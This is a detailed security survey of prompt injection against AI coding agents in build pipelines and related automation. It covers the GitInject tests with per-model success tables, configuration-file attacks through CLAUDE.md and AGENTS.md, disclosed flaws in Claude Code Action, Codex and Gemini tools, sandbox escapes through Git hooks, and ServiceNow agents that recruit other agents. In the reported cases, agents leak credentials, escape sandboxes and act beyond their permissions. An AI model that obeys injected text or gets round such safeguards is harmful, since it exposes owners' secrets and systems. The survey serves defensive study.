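On 26 June 2026, GitHub limited which runs can write to the default branch's cache. Under the rule described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a run that would use this cache can only read it if someone who isn't a collaborator can cause the triggering event. A workflow that tries to save a file gets a warning and continues. Since anyone can open an issue in a public repository, the rule would have stopped Cline's triage run from altering the nightly run's files, even with the same agent, tools and prompt.

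The rule depends on who can cause the event, not on whose text the run reads. Runs started by a push, a schedule or a manual request can still write to the default branch's cache. If an owner schedules an agent to read the day's new issues every evening, instead of starting it for each one, GitHub treats the run as trusted, although the agent reads the same text from strangers. If the agent can run commands, an attacker can use the same route that Cline left open.

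Owners can close that gap manually. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes a setting from September 2026 that limits a workflow's access to the cache. GitHub lets owners apply it to a single job. An owner could use it to make the evening agent's access read-only, but would first have to realise that the agent can access the cache.

The restrictions also do little to stop runs from reading cached files. GitHub's *Dependency caching* warns that a run from a fork can load these files, so owners shouldn't keep secrets in them. It also says that workflows should treat whatever they load as untrusted. That is hard to do with components, because a project loads them in order to execute them. A release job can check each file against a known hash or download the components again.

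### OpenAI's Codex release pipeline

In November 2026 the security company Depi disclosed a similar chain that began at the Codex issue labeller, where the worst outcome had seemed to be a wrong label. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes crossing four boundaries: from an issue's text to the agent, from the agent's sandbox to the credentials in the runner's memory, from the labelling run to a more privileged build through the cache, and from that build to the identity that npm trusts to publish Codex. Worty and Madder write that they gained control over publishing for the real package. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) gives a narrower account, in which Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment and released nothing malicious. Depi also tested the sandbox escape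 under a looser setting than the one in OpenAI's public workflow, and GitHub's June restriction may block the cache step, so it remains unproven that the whole chain would have worked against OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the workflow by replacing the agent with a plain model call that has no tools, so a stranger's text can still affect the label but can no longer lead the model to run a command.

### Instructions that outlast a run

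A stored file can also influence a later agent without containing any code. Many agents load an *agent configuration file*, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, from the folder they work in and treat it as instructions from the project's owner. If one agent can write to that folder, it can copy a sentence from a stranger's issue into the configuration file. A second, more privileged agent that later starts work in the folder can then treat that sentence as an instruction from the owner, even if it never reads the issue.

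Checks for altered programs might not catch this, because the file contains ordinary prose and belongs in the folder. The limits on caches don't cover it either if both agents work in the same job, because the files stay on the runner's disk. An owner can avoid the problem by giving the second agent a new runner and a fresh copy of the project's reviewed files, and passing it only the results it needs from the first.

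## When a pipeline starts an agent

A stranger's issue or pull request can start a run that launches an agent to answer, sort or review it. Cline's triage workflow worked this way. The agent can use whatever the run holds, which normally includes a job token and a key for the model provider. It often also has tools for running commands or posting comments.

The agent's response can start further runs, because a comment, an approval or a pushed commit is also an event. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that GitHub's rule against runs starting other runs covers only the job token, whereas Claude Code Action normally uses a token from Anthropic's GitHub App. One agent's comment can therefore become another agent's input.

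Claude Code Action is by far the most common of these tools. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mention it, compared with about 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI action. Some of these files may never run.

### Attacking agents in live pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test prompt injection on real GitHub runners. For each test, GitInject creates a temporary public repository, installs a workflow with any secrets it needs, and places the attack in an issue, a pull request or a file. It then triggers the workflow, waits for the run to finish, checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

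For most attacks, the program checks the repository for signs of success, such as a stolen token in a public comment. A manipulated review leaves no such trace, because the attack succeeds when the reviewer fails to mention a flaw. In those cases, the researchers used a language model to judge the review and checked each reported verdict by hand.

The imagined attacker can open issues and pull requests and post comments, but can't push to the main branch or read secrets. In this scenario, no maintainer approves the run before the agent starts. If a project does require approval, no attack works unless a maintainer approves the run. The agent is then exposed again, because approval doesn't change what it reads.

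The tests covered eleven named attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Six add an agent configuration file to a pull request. For each of three formats (`CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `GEMINI.md`), one attack is meant to steal a credential and another to mislead a reviewer. The other five put text in an issue or a pull request's description. Two of those are meant to steal a job token or key, one to mislead a reviewer, one to list the owner's private repositories, and one to run up the owner's bill.

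The table counts pairings of an attack with a workflow. A pairing is a success if the attack worked on at least one of the models tested. The split between files and text is calculated from the full results.

| Attacker's aim | Succeeded | Through a configuration file | Through issue or pull request text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 5 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Mislead a reviewer | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
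| List private repositories | 1 of 3 | Not tested | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the bill | 4 of 4 | Not tested | 4 of 4 |
| Total | 15 of 23 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 16 |

The total of 15 includes both serious attacks and the billing attack, which is a nuisance. The billing attack worked on every agent because it only requires the model to do a lot of work, which a helpful model tends to do. In the test on Claude Opus 4.7, one malicious pull request cost the owner $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the model refused. Excluding the billing attack, text succeeded in 4 of 12 pairings.

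### Configuration files from unmerged contributions

Configuration files worked so well because the agents treated a stranger's file as the owner's instructions. At the start of a review, the checkout copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, including any configuration file the stranger added. The agent's software loads that file before the model reads the pull request. Anthropic's action tells the model to always follow `CLAUDE.md`, and the Codex and Gemini tools similarly load their own configuration files.

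When the software presents a stranger's configuration file as the owner's and the model obeys it, the mistake is the software's, whereas obeying a sentence in a pull request's description is the model's own mistake. Training models to distrust pull request text doesn't correct the software's mistake. Seven of the nine models followed both of the configuration-file attacks aimed at them, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted.

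| Model | Configuration-file attacks that worked | Text attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

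(This table leaves out the billing attack and two tests of Cline's agent.)

The two columns show results for different attacks, so it is fairer to compare results when the same model receives the same instruction by both routes. Isbarov and colleagues made 14 such comparisons with the seven vulnerable models. In ten, the instruction worked when it was in the configuration file but failed when it was in the pull request's description. In the other four, it worked in both places.

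One of these comparisons involved Google's API key. The Gemini tool removes the key from the environment of any command the agent runs, but the tool's own process still holds it. An instruction to recover the key from that process failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it was in the description, but succeeded every time when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

The attacks on reviewers needed no commands or stolen keys. A pull request added both a security module with a subtle flaw and a configuration file that excluded that kind of flaw from the review. Claude reported the flaw when the configuration file was absent but not when it was present. An attacker could try the same method on GitHub's Copilot review, which also reads its instructions from the branch under review.

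The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted the attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both files. The results therefore don't show that newer models solve the problem, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. They also apply only to the versions tested, since all three companies have released newer models and may have changed their actions after the researchers reported the flaws to them.

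### Who could use these attacks

Some of these attacks would be harder for an outsider to carry out from a fork than the success counts suggest. An agent needs a key to call its model, but a `pull_request` run from a fork gets no secrets. The researchers therefore changed Google's workflow to use `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning. GitHub blocks that trigger by default, which should make owners less likely to choose it by accident.

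The Claude and Codex review workflows kept their published `pull_request` trigger. Under GitHub's rules, a stranger's fork could start a working agent in these workflows only if the owner had supplied a key in some other way. The rules also limited any job token stolen from the run to reading the repository.

Anyone who can push a branch to the repository, including many coding agents, faces neither obstacle. The agent in the earlier toy example could add a configuration file to its own branch to give instructions to the agent that reviews its work. The reviewing agent's credentials would then be part of the first agent's effective authority.

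### How reliable the results are

Every test on GitHub gave the same result in all five of its runs. By the Wilson interval used earlier for Goel's experiment, the true success rate could be as low as 56.6% after five successes, or as high as 43.4% after five failures. But an attack with a 43.4% success rate would fail five times in a row only about 6% of the time, so consistent results across so many tests suggest that most of the true rates are closer to 0% or 100%. Any single attack could still have failed by chance.

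The consistent results could also have depended on the particular wording of each attack. To check this, Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for each route, configuration files and pull request descriptions. They tried each paraphrase once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 in configuration files succeeded, and all 20 in pull request descriptions failed.

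The researchers also ran the two Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks succeeded through `CLAUDE.md` in all five runs on each platform. Both failed through the description in every run on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, attacks through the description stole a token in all five runs and misled the reviewer in one of five.

The researchers hypothesize that the Hugging Face agent does not separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions. They wrote the workflows for both platforms themselves, so the results can't be used to judge GitLab's own agent product, but they do show that the configuration-file problem isn't limited to GitHub.

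### Why simulated tests missed most of the attacks

Researchers often test agents in a simulator, which gives the model imitation tools with prepared responses. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with their own results from live pipelines on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live pipelines, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69 combinations.

| Simulator | Successful attacks it predicted | Failed attacks it predicted | Overall agreement |
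|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 47 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 55 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 55 of 55 | 79.7% |

The agreement figures are misleading because InjecAgent and ToolEmu reached 79.7% by predicting that every attack would fail, and so missed every successful one. AgentDojo had lower agreement but was the only one to detect any successful attacks.

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked the files that a real runner contains. GitHub's checkout step, for example, saves the job token on the runner's disk by default so that later steps can use it. If a model searched for the token as instructed, a simulator returned an empty result and recorded a failure, while a real runner returned a working credential. AgentDojo also recorded eight attacks as successful that would fail on a real runner, because it didn't reproduce the sandbox and network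 rules that block them.

The simulators were bound to do poorly in this comparison because six of the ten tasks depended on features of a live runner, and the simulators' developers hadn't designed them for pipelines. The 69 combinations reuse those ten tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 69 separate tasks would. The results are a good reason to test pipeline agents on real runners, but a simulator that included the missing files might do much better.

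Live testing also ruled out an attack that had seemed convincing in theory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test. A workflow for repairing failed builds would pass that message to an agent, which could then move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account, but the agent never started when the attack came from a fork, because GitHub omits some information about forks that the workflow requires.

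The researchers dropped the attack because a stranger couldn't use it. It is still a clear example of second-order execution, since an agent confined to side branches could use a failing test to get the repair agent to move a tag. Other projects that refer to the tag would then fetch the unreviewed code, as happened in the tj-actions attack.

### Flaws disclosed in existing agents

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* described an attack on Google's Gemini CLI repository. In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported the "Comment and Control" attacks, which Aonan Guan found with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong. RyotaK and Microsoft (2026) disclosed flaws in Claude Code Action in June. In July, Levi's *GitLost* described a leak through GitHub Agentic Workflows. Wiz's undated *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub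 Actions (Part 2/2)* surveyed GitHub actions from several companies.

| Published | Finder | Agent | What the workflow trusted | Authority reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Daelman (Aikido) | Gemini CLI | Issue text | Gemini key, Google Cloud token, job token with write access | Google fixed it within four days |
| April 2026 | Guan, Liu and Zhong | Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Commands and credentials on the runner | Anthropic rated it critical, blocked one command and paid $100 |
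| April 2026 | Guan, Liu and Zhong | Gemini CLI Action | Issue text and comments | Gemini key | Google added warnings to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
| April 2026 | Guan, Liu and Zhong | GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue that a maintainer assigned | Credentials on the runner | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation and paid $500 |
| June 2026 | RyotaK (GMO Flatt Security) | Claude Code Action | Any GitHub App; in an example workflow, anyone's issue | Token that can write to code and workflow files | Anthropic fixed the App check in four days and other flaws over several months, and paid $4,800 |
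| June 2026 | Microsoft | Claude Code Action | Issue and pull request text | Anthropic key and possibly other credentials | Anthropic fixed it within a week |
| July 2026 | Levi (Noma) | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Text of an assigned issue | Read access to private repositories | GitHub hadn't added the documentation warning that Noma proposed |
| Undated | Wiz | Claude Code Action and Codex action | A bot's name, under looser settings | The ability to start the agent | OpenAI tightened its settings; Anthropic clarified its documentation |

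Most of these are demonstrations in test environments. Daelman, for example, used a private copy of Google's repository with test credentials. The agent could run only a few approved commands, but one of them edited issues, which was enough to publish a secret.

### Who can start the agent

Like the Codex action, Claude Code Action normally checks that whoever starts it has write access, but RyotaK found that it skipped this check for every GitHub App. Owners choose which Apps to install, but anyone can create an App and use it to open an issue in a public repository that has never installed it. Anthropic's own repository for the action had a vulnerable workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that use it.

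Wiz found related problems where owners had relaxed the check for bots. If an owner allowed a bot by name, an attacker could register an App under that name, as long as it wasn't taken. An outsider could also get Dependabot to act on the outsider's own pull request, which made Dependabot a confused deputy like the compiler in Hardy's example. GitHub then listed Dependabot as the cause of the run, although the agent was still reading the outsider's text.

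The second set of flaws RyotaK found could be exploited without an App, and they show how one agent's modest permissions can lead to a more powerful agent. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start Claude with a job token that could write to issues. Anthropic's documentation gave this as an example of "extremely limited permissions". An attacker could extract the token through the summary of Claude's work that the run published.

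That token let the attacker edit other people's issues. If a trusted developer wrote an issue asking Claude for help, the attacker could change it before a second Claude workflow read it. The second workflow would then treat the attacker's text as a trusted request, and its run could obtain write access to the code and workflow files. Permission to edit issues therefore led to control of the repository, through much the same race that Khan found in Copilot.

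Anthropic stopped publishing the summary by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the triggering event. RyotaK still advises against opening the action to everyone and reports finding around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

### Fixes that left another way in

An agent's software has to hold a key to call its model, which makes the key hard to protect from the agent. After RyotaK's reports, Anthropic removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude runs. Microsoft then found that Claude's file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could still read the key. Once altered, the key also got past GitHub's automatic redaction of secrets. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening sensitive system files.

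The fixes for Guan's attacks were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's added warnings left the Gemini agent with the same tools, and that the attack on Claude should still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't tried a full bypass. GitHub had given Copilot extra protection by filtering the environment, scanning output for secrets and restricting network access. Guan writes in the copy of his post on ThreatCluster that he got past all three.

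A model's caution helps only if the model recognises sensitive data. Wiz found that models protected familiar workflow secrets but could miss credential files that earlier steps had created, such as those for logging in to a cloud account. In one test, Gemini declined to create an issue containing such a file's contents, but then printed them in the workflow log.

### Leaking data without changing anything

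GitLost shows that an agent can do damage with read access alone. Levi set up a workflow in which an agent answered assigned issues and could read other repositories in the same organisation. An issue that looked like an ordinary business request led the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. A small change of wording bypassed the GitHub safeguards meant to prevent this.

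Levi calls this a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* puts more of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. Both are partly right. A job token covers only one repository, so this leak is possible only if an owner supplies a broader credential, but that owner might still reasonably expect the safeguards to work. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, GitHub didn't respond when The Register asked about the flaw.

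GitHub has since made Agentic Workflows generally available. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), agents get read-only access by default and separate jobs make any changes. These protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that an owner grants directly. They also might not stop a leak like GitLost, in which the agent read a file it had access to and posted the kind of comment it was meant to post.

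### How common the problem is

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program called JAW to search for vulnerable workflows. JAW works out what an outsider must write to start the agent, follows marked text to see how it appears in the prompt, and tests which tools the agent can use. It then writes an attack and revises it until the attack works within those limits.

JAW identified 4,174 GitHub workflows that an attacker could hijack, across 15 widely used actions. Wang and colleagues found 496 exploitable workflows. The figures aren't directly comparable because JAW's threat model also covers agents that only an authorised person can start, if that person might start one after an outsider has planted hidden text.

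Microsoft has already seen attackers attempt prompt injection against several companies' agents in public repositories. In one attempt, an issue got an agent to propose a documentation change containing a hidden script that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if someone had merged and published it. The repository was a fork of a major project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to find out which attacks worked.

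## Automation outside the code pipeline

Many programs besides pipelines act on files and records that an agent can change. A package installer runs scripts from the packages it downloads, a deployment tool copies a repository's contents to live systems, and an office assistant can hand a task to a second assistant. There is less evidence about agents here than for GitHub Actions, and much of it is vendors' documentation of their own products.

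### Install scripts and repository hooks

When someone installs a package, the package manager may run scripts that came with it. The scripts have the permissions of the process that started the installation, which could belong to a developer or a pipeline run. Agents routinely install packages, and one short command can run scripts from many packages without the agent having read those scripts.

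Execution is first-order if the agent installs the package itself, and second-order if the agent only adds the package to the project's dependency list and the package's script runs later, on a colleague's laptop or in a release job.

npm used to run these scripts automatically, including the one in the unauthorised Cline release. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that version 12 came out on 8 July. It blocks install scripts from a project's dependencies unless the project allows them. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that attackers like install scripts because they don't have to wait for anyone to use the package. pnpm, a rival package manager, had turned them off in January 2025.

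Even with the new default, a package's ordinary code still runs when the project uses it, for instance during tests. According to a blogger, Robert, developers save the list of allowed scripts in the repository, so an agent that can edit the repository could presumably also add a script to the list. Changes to that list deserve the same attention as changes to a workflow file.

*Git*, the program that most developers use to record changes to code, can run scripts called *hooks* at certain moments, such as just before it saves a commit. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a vulnerability record, describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor. An agent misled by prompt injection could write to Git's settings, including the hooks, and Git would run the new hook outside the agent's sandbox the next time something triggered it, without any action by the user. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5, and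 the record lists no known exploitation as of February 2026.

That is second-order execution on a single machine. The security company Novee described another way to exploit the same flaw. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*, an attacker could hide the hook in a repository that the developer then copied, so the agent didn't have to write it.

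Some agents have hooks of their own. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed that when a developer opened a project, the repository's settings could make Claude Code run commands and expose the developer's Anthropic key. Their employer, Check Point, adds that this could happen before the user consented to anything. The researchers reported the flaws to Anthropic and worked with its security team to address them.

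In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found the same pattern in several coding agents, including Codex and Gemini CLI. In almost every case, the agent could escape its sandbox just by writing something that a program outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe.

### A clean-looking repository

Setting up a project can be dangerous even when the files in its repository look harmless. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. They put an ordinary-looking project on GitHub, and a developer asked Claude Code to get it running.

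Claude Code installed the project's components, tried to use the program and got an error message with instructions to run a setup step. It ran the step, which called a script in the repository. The script looked up an attacker-controlled entry in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names and addresses, and executed the entry's value as a command.

The attacker gained a live connection through which they could run commands as the developer's user and read every credential in that environment. The developer saw only two routine lines of output and no suspicious request for approval. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without changing the repository.

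Strictly, this was first-order execution, because Claude Code ran the setup step itself with permissions it was already using. But it belongs here because Claude Code had no chance to read the harmful command. npm's new default wouldn't have helped, since the harmful script was part of the project's own setup. A sandbox without the developer's credentials or open network access would have limited the damage.

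Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner or human reviewer could catch the attack, because the malicious command isn't in the repository. That seems too strong, since the repository does contain the script that executes whatever it fetches, and a careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what it would fetch. They also describe only one successful demonstration and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack would work.

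They propose that agents show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. Downloads are difficult to check because an attacker could return a harmless value when the agent checks and a harmful one a moment later, the same kind of race that affected Copilot. Running unfamiliar projects on a machine with no valuable credentials is a defense that doesn't depend on this check.

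### Terraform: the preview can run code

*Terraform* creates and changes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, to match a set of configuration files. A *plan* previews the changes, and an *apply* then makes them. Companies often let people and agents start plans freely but require approval for an apply, because they assume a preview is harmless.

HashiCorp's *Security model* covers HCP Terraform, the company's hosted Terraform service. A commit to a connected repository automatically queues a plan, and a pull request from within the repository does too by default. Both a plan and an apply can run arbitrary code with access to all the workspace's variables and to Terraform's *state*, its record of the resources it manages. The variables may include cloud keys, and the state may include database passwords.

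HashiCorp says that permission to run a Terraform plan is equivalent, for security purposes, to permission to write. The distinction between the two exists to prevent accidents. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it on the website, but code that runs during a plan can still read it. HashiCorp also places malicious contributions to a connected repository outside the service's threat model, and tells owners to control who can write to the repository. Pull requests from forks don't start plans automatically, so the risk comes from insiders, including agents that work on the repository's own branches.

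McBride (2025), in *Terraform Cloud token abuse turns speculative plan into remote code execution*, ran a plan that could never lead to an apply, extracted the cloud keys from the machine running it, and showed that an attacker could use those keys to change infrastructure without going through version control. No agent was involved, but an agent with permission to start the same kind of plan would effectively have the same authority.

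Atlantis, an open-source tool that runs Terraform on pull requests, has a similar problem. Its *Security* page warns that requiring approval before an apply is not enough, because Atlantis plans automatically, usually on a server with credentials for the company's infrastructure. A GitHub run for a fork does not start with such credentials. Atlantis also reads its own configuration file from the pull request's branch. By default it ignores pull requests from forks, and its documentation advises against using it on public repositories.

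HashiCorp now promotes HCP Terraform as a way to control agents. According to InfoQ (2026), the problem is that a person might review a change carefully before applying it, whereas an agent can write a configuration, run a plan, look at the result and try again in a loop. HashiCorp's approach subjects agents to the same controls as everyone else, including restricted identities for each project and automatic policies that every change must satisfy.

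These controls help prevent mistakes, but HashiCorp says that Terraform evaluates the policies between the plan and the apply, after any code in the plan has run. HashiCorp also advises owners in its security documentation to treat policies as guardrails and not as a security boundary. An agent that runs twenty plans gives its code twenty opportunities to read the workspace's secrets, even if the policies reject every proposed change.

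Owners can make plans less dangerous by replacing stored cloud keys with short-lived ones. According to HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform's run environment*, each short-lived credential records whether the run is planning or applying, so the cloud provider can give a plan fewer rights. The provider could then limit a plan to reading cloud resources, though the plan could still read any passwords in the state.

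### Argo CD: a commit becomes a deployment

Argo CD keeps a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs packaged applications, in line with a Git repository. With automatic syncing turned on, it checks the repository at least every three minutes and applies any differences to the cluster. By default, it does this with an administrator-level role.

Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* presents it as an advantage that a pipeline no longer needs access to Argo CD's server to deploy software, because it can push a commit instead. This removes a credential from the pipeline. For an agent working there, it reduces P(a) but leaves E(a) much as it was, since the commit triggers the deployment.

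Argo CD's *Security* warns that someone with write access to a trusted repository could deploy malicious software or remove resources from the cluster. Automatic syncing deletes resources only if an owner enables deletion. The repository can also refer to files in other repositories, including ones that aren't on Argo CD's list of permitted repositories, so a reviewer might approve a short reference without seeing what it brings in. Owners can reduce the damage by limiting Argo CD's write access to the parts of the cluster that it manages.

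Recovering from a bad commit can also be awkward. Argo CD can't roll back an application while automatic syncing is on. If the owner has also enabled "self-healing", Argo CD reverses changes made directly to the cluster, by default after five seconds, so it could undo an administrator's manual repair. The administrator has to correct the repository or turn off the automation.

All of this is documented behaviour. Neither Argo CD's documentation nor HashiCorp's describes an incident in which an agent caused harm this way.

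### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

In workplace software, the reacting system may be another agent. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that a user with few permissions could exploit this to reach records that only an administrator should see.

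Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description, and an administrator asked an agent to categorise it. The agent was meant only to read and summarise tickets, but it followed the hidden instructions and recruited a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

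The agents could do this because, by default, they run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. They followed instructions from the person who wrote the ticket while using the administrator's permissions, which makes this another example of a confused deputy. The same request from a junior employee would have exposed only what that employee could see. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the system and to give a user the administrator role.

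Three default settings made the recruitment possible. The standard language models supported it, ServiceNow put agents on the same channel into one team, and newly published agents were discoverable by the others. But the attack also required the second agent's tools to run unsupervised, without a person reviewing each action first. Costello doesn't say whether the tools in the test were unsupervised by default, so it is hard to tell how many customers were exposed.

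ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. The Hacker News (2025) gives the same account. ServiceNow's answer is defensible in that customers can change every setting involved, but AppOmni argues that many of them don't know the settings exist. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for powerful tools and small teams of agents that can each do only one kind of task. It also has a commercial interest in the issue, since it launched a monitoring service for ServiceNow's agents on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025).

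The case fits the definition of second-order execution only loosely, because the second agent acted on records and didn't run code supplied by the attacker. But authority grew in the same way. GitLost leaked private data in a similar way but needed only one agent.

### Scheduled jobs and cloud functions

The evidence is thinnest for automation triggered by a timer or a cloud event. Hall and Engelbrecht mention that an attacker who controlled the developer's machine could add a scheduled job before disconnecting, and so keep access after the agent had finished, but they don't report testing this.

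A *cloud function* is a small program that a cloud provider runs in response to an event, such as a file arriving. An agent that can supply the file may be able to influence the function. None of the work described here tests that case, and how much the agent could achieve would depend on what the function does with the file.

### Logs, approvals and identity

The table compares these systems with GitHub Actions. It describes typical or default behaviour, which owners can often change.

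| System | Is the run logged? | Is there an approval gate? | Can it tell an agent's change from a person's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Yes, in a log for each run | For some runs and secrets | For some agents, such as Copilot |
| Install scripts and Git hooks on a developer's machine | Often only as terminal output, if at all | For dependencies' install scripts in npm 12; not for the Cursor hook | Not in general |
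| HCP Terraform | Yes, in the run history | Before an apply, but not before an automatic plan | Not from a commit |
| Argo CD | In Git's history and the cluster's events | If syncing is manual | Only as far as the Git account shows it |
| ServiceNow's agents | AppOmni recommends monitoring their actions | If the tool is supervised | Unclear from the public accounts |

Developers' machines have the weakest records. Cohen and colleagues point out that a company can log build steps and monitor connections between online services, but on a laptop one program can write a file and another can run it moments later with no record linking the two. Their company sells a product for this problem, but the two lines of output in the 0DIN demonstration support their point.

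Even good records can omit who deployed a change or what a plan did. According to Argo CD's documentation, Git's history doesn't match events in the cluster one for one, because one person may commit a change and another may deploy it later. HCP Terraform's history would list a plan that stole a key as an ordinary plan, perhaps followed by a passed policy check.

These systems differ more in when approval happens than in whether it is available. npm 12 and ServiceNow's supervised mode both require approval before the risky action. Terraform's usual approval comes after the plan has had access to the secrets.

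Distinguishing agents from people is the least developed of the three. HCP Terraform doesn't link the account that made a commit to any of its own accounts, so giving an agent a separate Git identity wouldn't change how the service treats its commits. The repository's owner would have to restrict that identity before the commit reached Terraform. Labeling agents wouldn't have been enough in the ServiceNow case either, because the system needed to detect that an untrusted user had written the text the agent was following.

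## Which defences work and what they cost

An owner can shrink an agent's effective authority by limiting who can start a run, what can influence it, or what it is allowed to do. In the formula for E(a), removing all of the agent's influence over a run removes that run's whole term, P(r), and giving the run fewer credentials makes the term smaller. Restricting who can start the run may do neither, because a colleague or a scheduled job can still start a run that executes the agent's code.

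### Limiting who can start a run

Restrictions on who can trigger an agent, such as the checks built into Claude Code Action and the Codex action, work best when the attacker has to start the run, as when a stranger's issue launches a triage agent. However, these restrictions also make the agent ignore outsiders.

GitHub offers a broader version, "workflow execution protections", which became generally available on 17 September (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*). An administrator lists the people, roles, apps and events that may start workflows, and GitHub checks the list before each run. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, Copilot can have its own entry, so an owner can let it push code without letting it start workflows.

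Rules can also cover a single workflow file, so a team could reserve its deployment workflow for a few named people and leave the tests open to everyone. That doesn't protect the deployment keys, because a contributor who can still run other workflows could put the same steps in a new file. The owner has to restrict the keys as well. If an agent can't start the tests, somebody else has to, and that person's run executes the agent's code.

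Other restrictions apply to particular triggers, such as the default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories. Since June 2026, new versions of GitHub's standard checkout action have also blocked fetching a fork's code in the most common kinds of pwn request, and GitHub later extended this block to older supported versions. It doesn't stop a script that fetches the code itself or a workflow that responds to a comment, and owners can switch it off.

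Workflow owners who had pinned the checkout action to an exact commit, the standard advice after the tj-actions attack, didn't get the change automatically and had to update by hand.

The checkout change leaves pull requests from inside the repository alone. It does nothing about an agent that works on the project's own branches.

### Human approval

The case for requiring a person's approval is that a run that never starts can't do any harm. Withholding approval stops even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a filter or a list of forbidden commands can miss.

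An approval can also be hard for software to give. Under the hold on suspicious runs that GitHub (2026) introduced in July, a collaborator with write access has to release each run through a logged-in web session, so an attacker who has stolen only an access token can't approve the attack. (An agent that controls a collaborator's browser might be able to.)

The most obvious objection to manual approval is delay, which is the reason GitHub gave when it let administrators skip the approval of Copilot's runs. A person who approves runs all day may also stop reading them, and Khan expected developers to automate the approvals. False alarms would make this worse. TechRepublic notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed the expected false-positive rate of its July hold, and advises owners to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue.

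Approval may also come from software. Copilot's reviews can now count towards a repository's required approvals, and Houwing recounts that workflows could originally approve pull requests and so satisfy a rule requiring approval. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022, but still let workflows approve pull requests by default so as not to break existing ones. In a repository that still allows this, an agent inside a pipeline might be able to give the approval that was meant to come from a person.

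Approval also offers no protection once the reviewer grants it. The reviewer may have checked an unchanged workflow file when the harmful edit was in a script, or read an issue that an attacker rewrote a second later.

The best reply to most of these objections is to require approval for access to credentials instead of for each run. Suppose the toy company's agent opens twenty pull requests a day and the company releases once. Requiring approval for every test run would mean at least twenty approvals a day. If the tests run without secrets, the company can require approval only for the daily release, and the agent gets its test results immediately. The company still has to review the twenty changes before merging them, but it would have to do that anyway.

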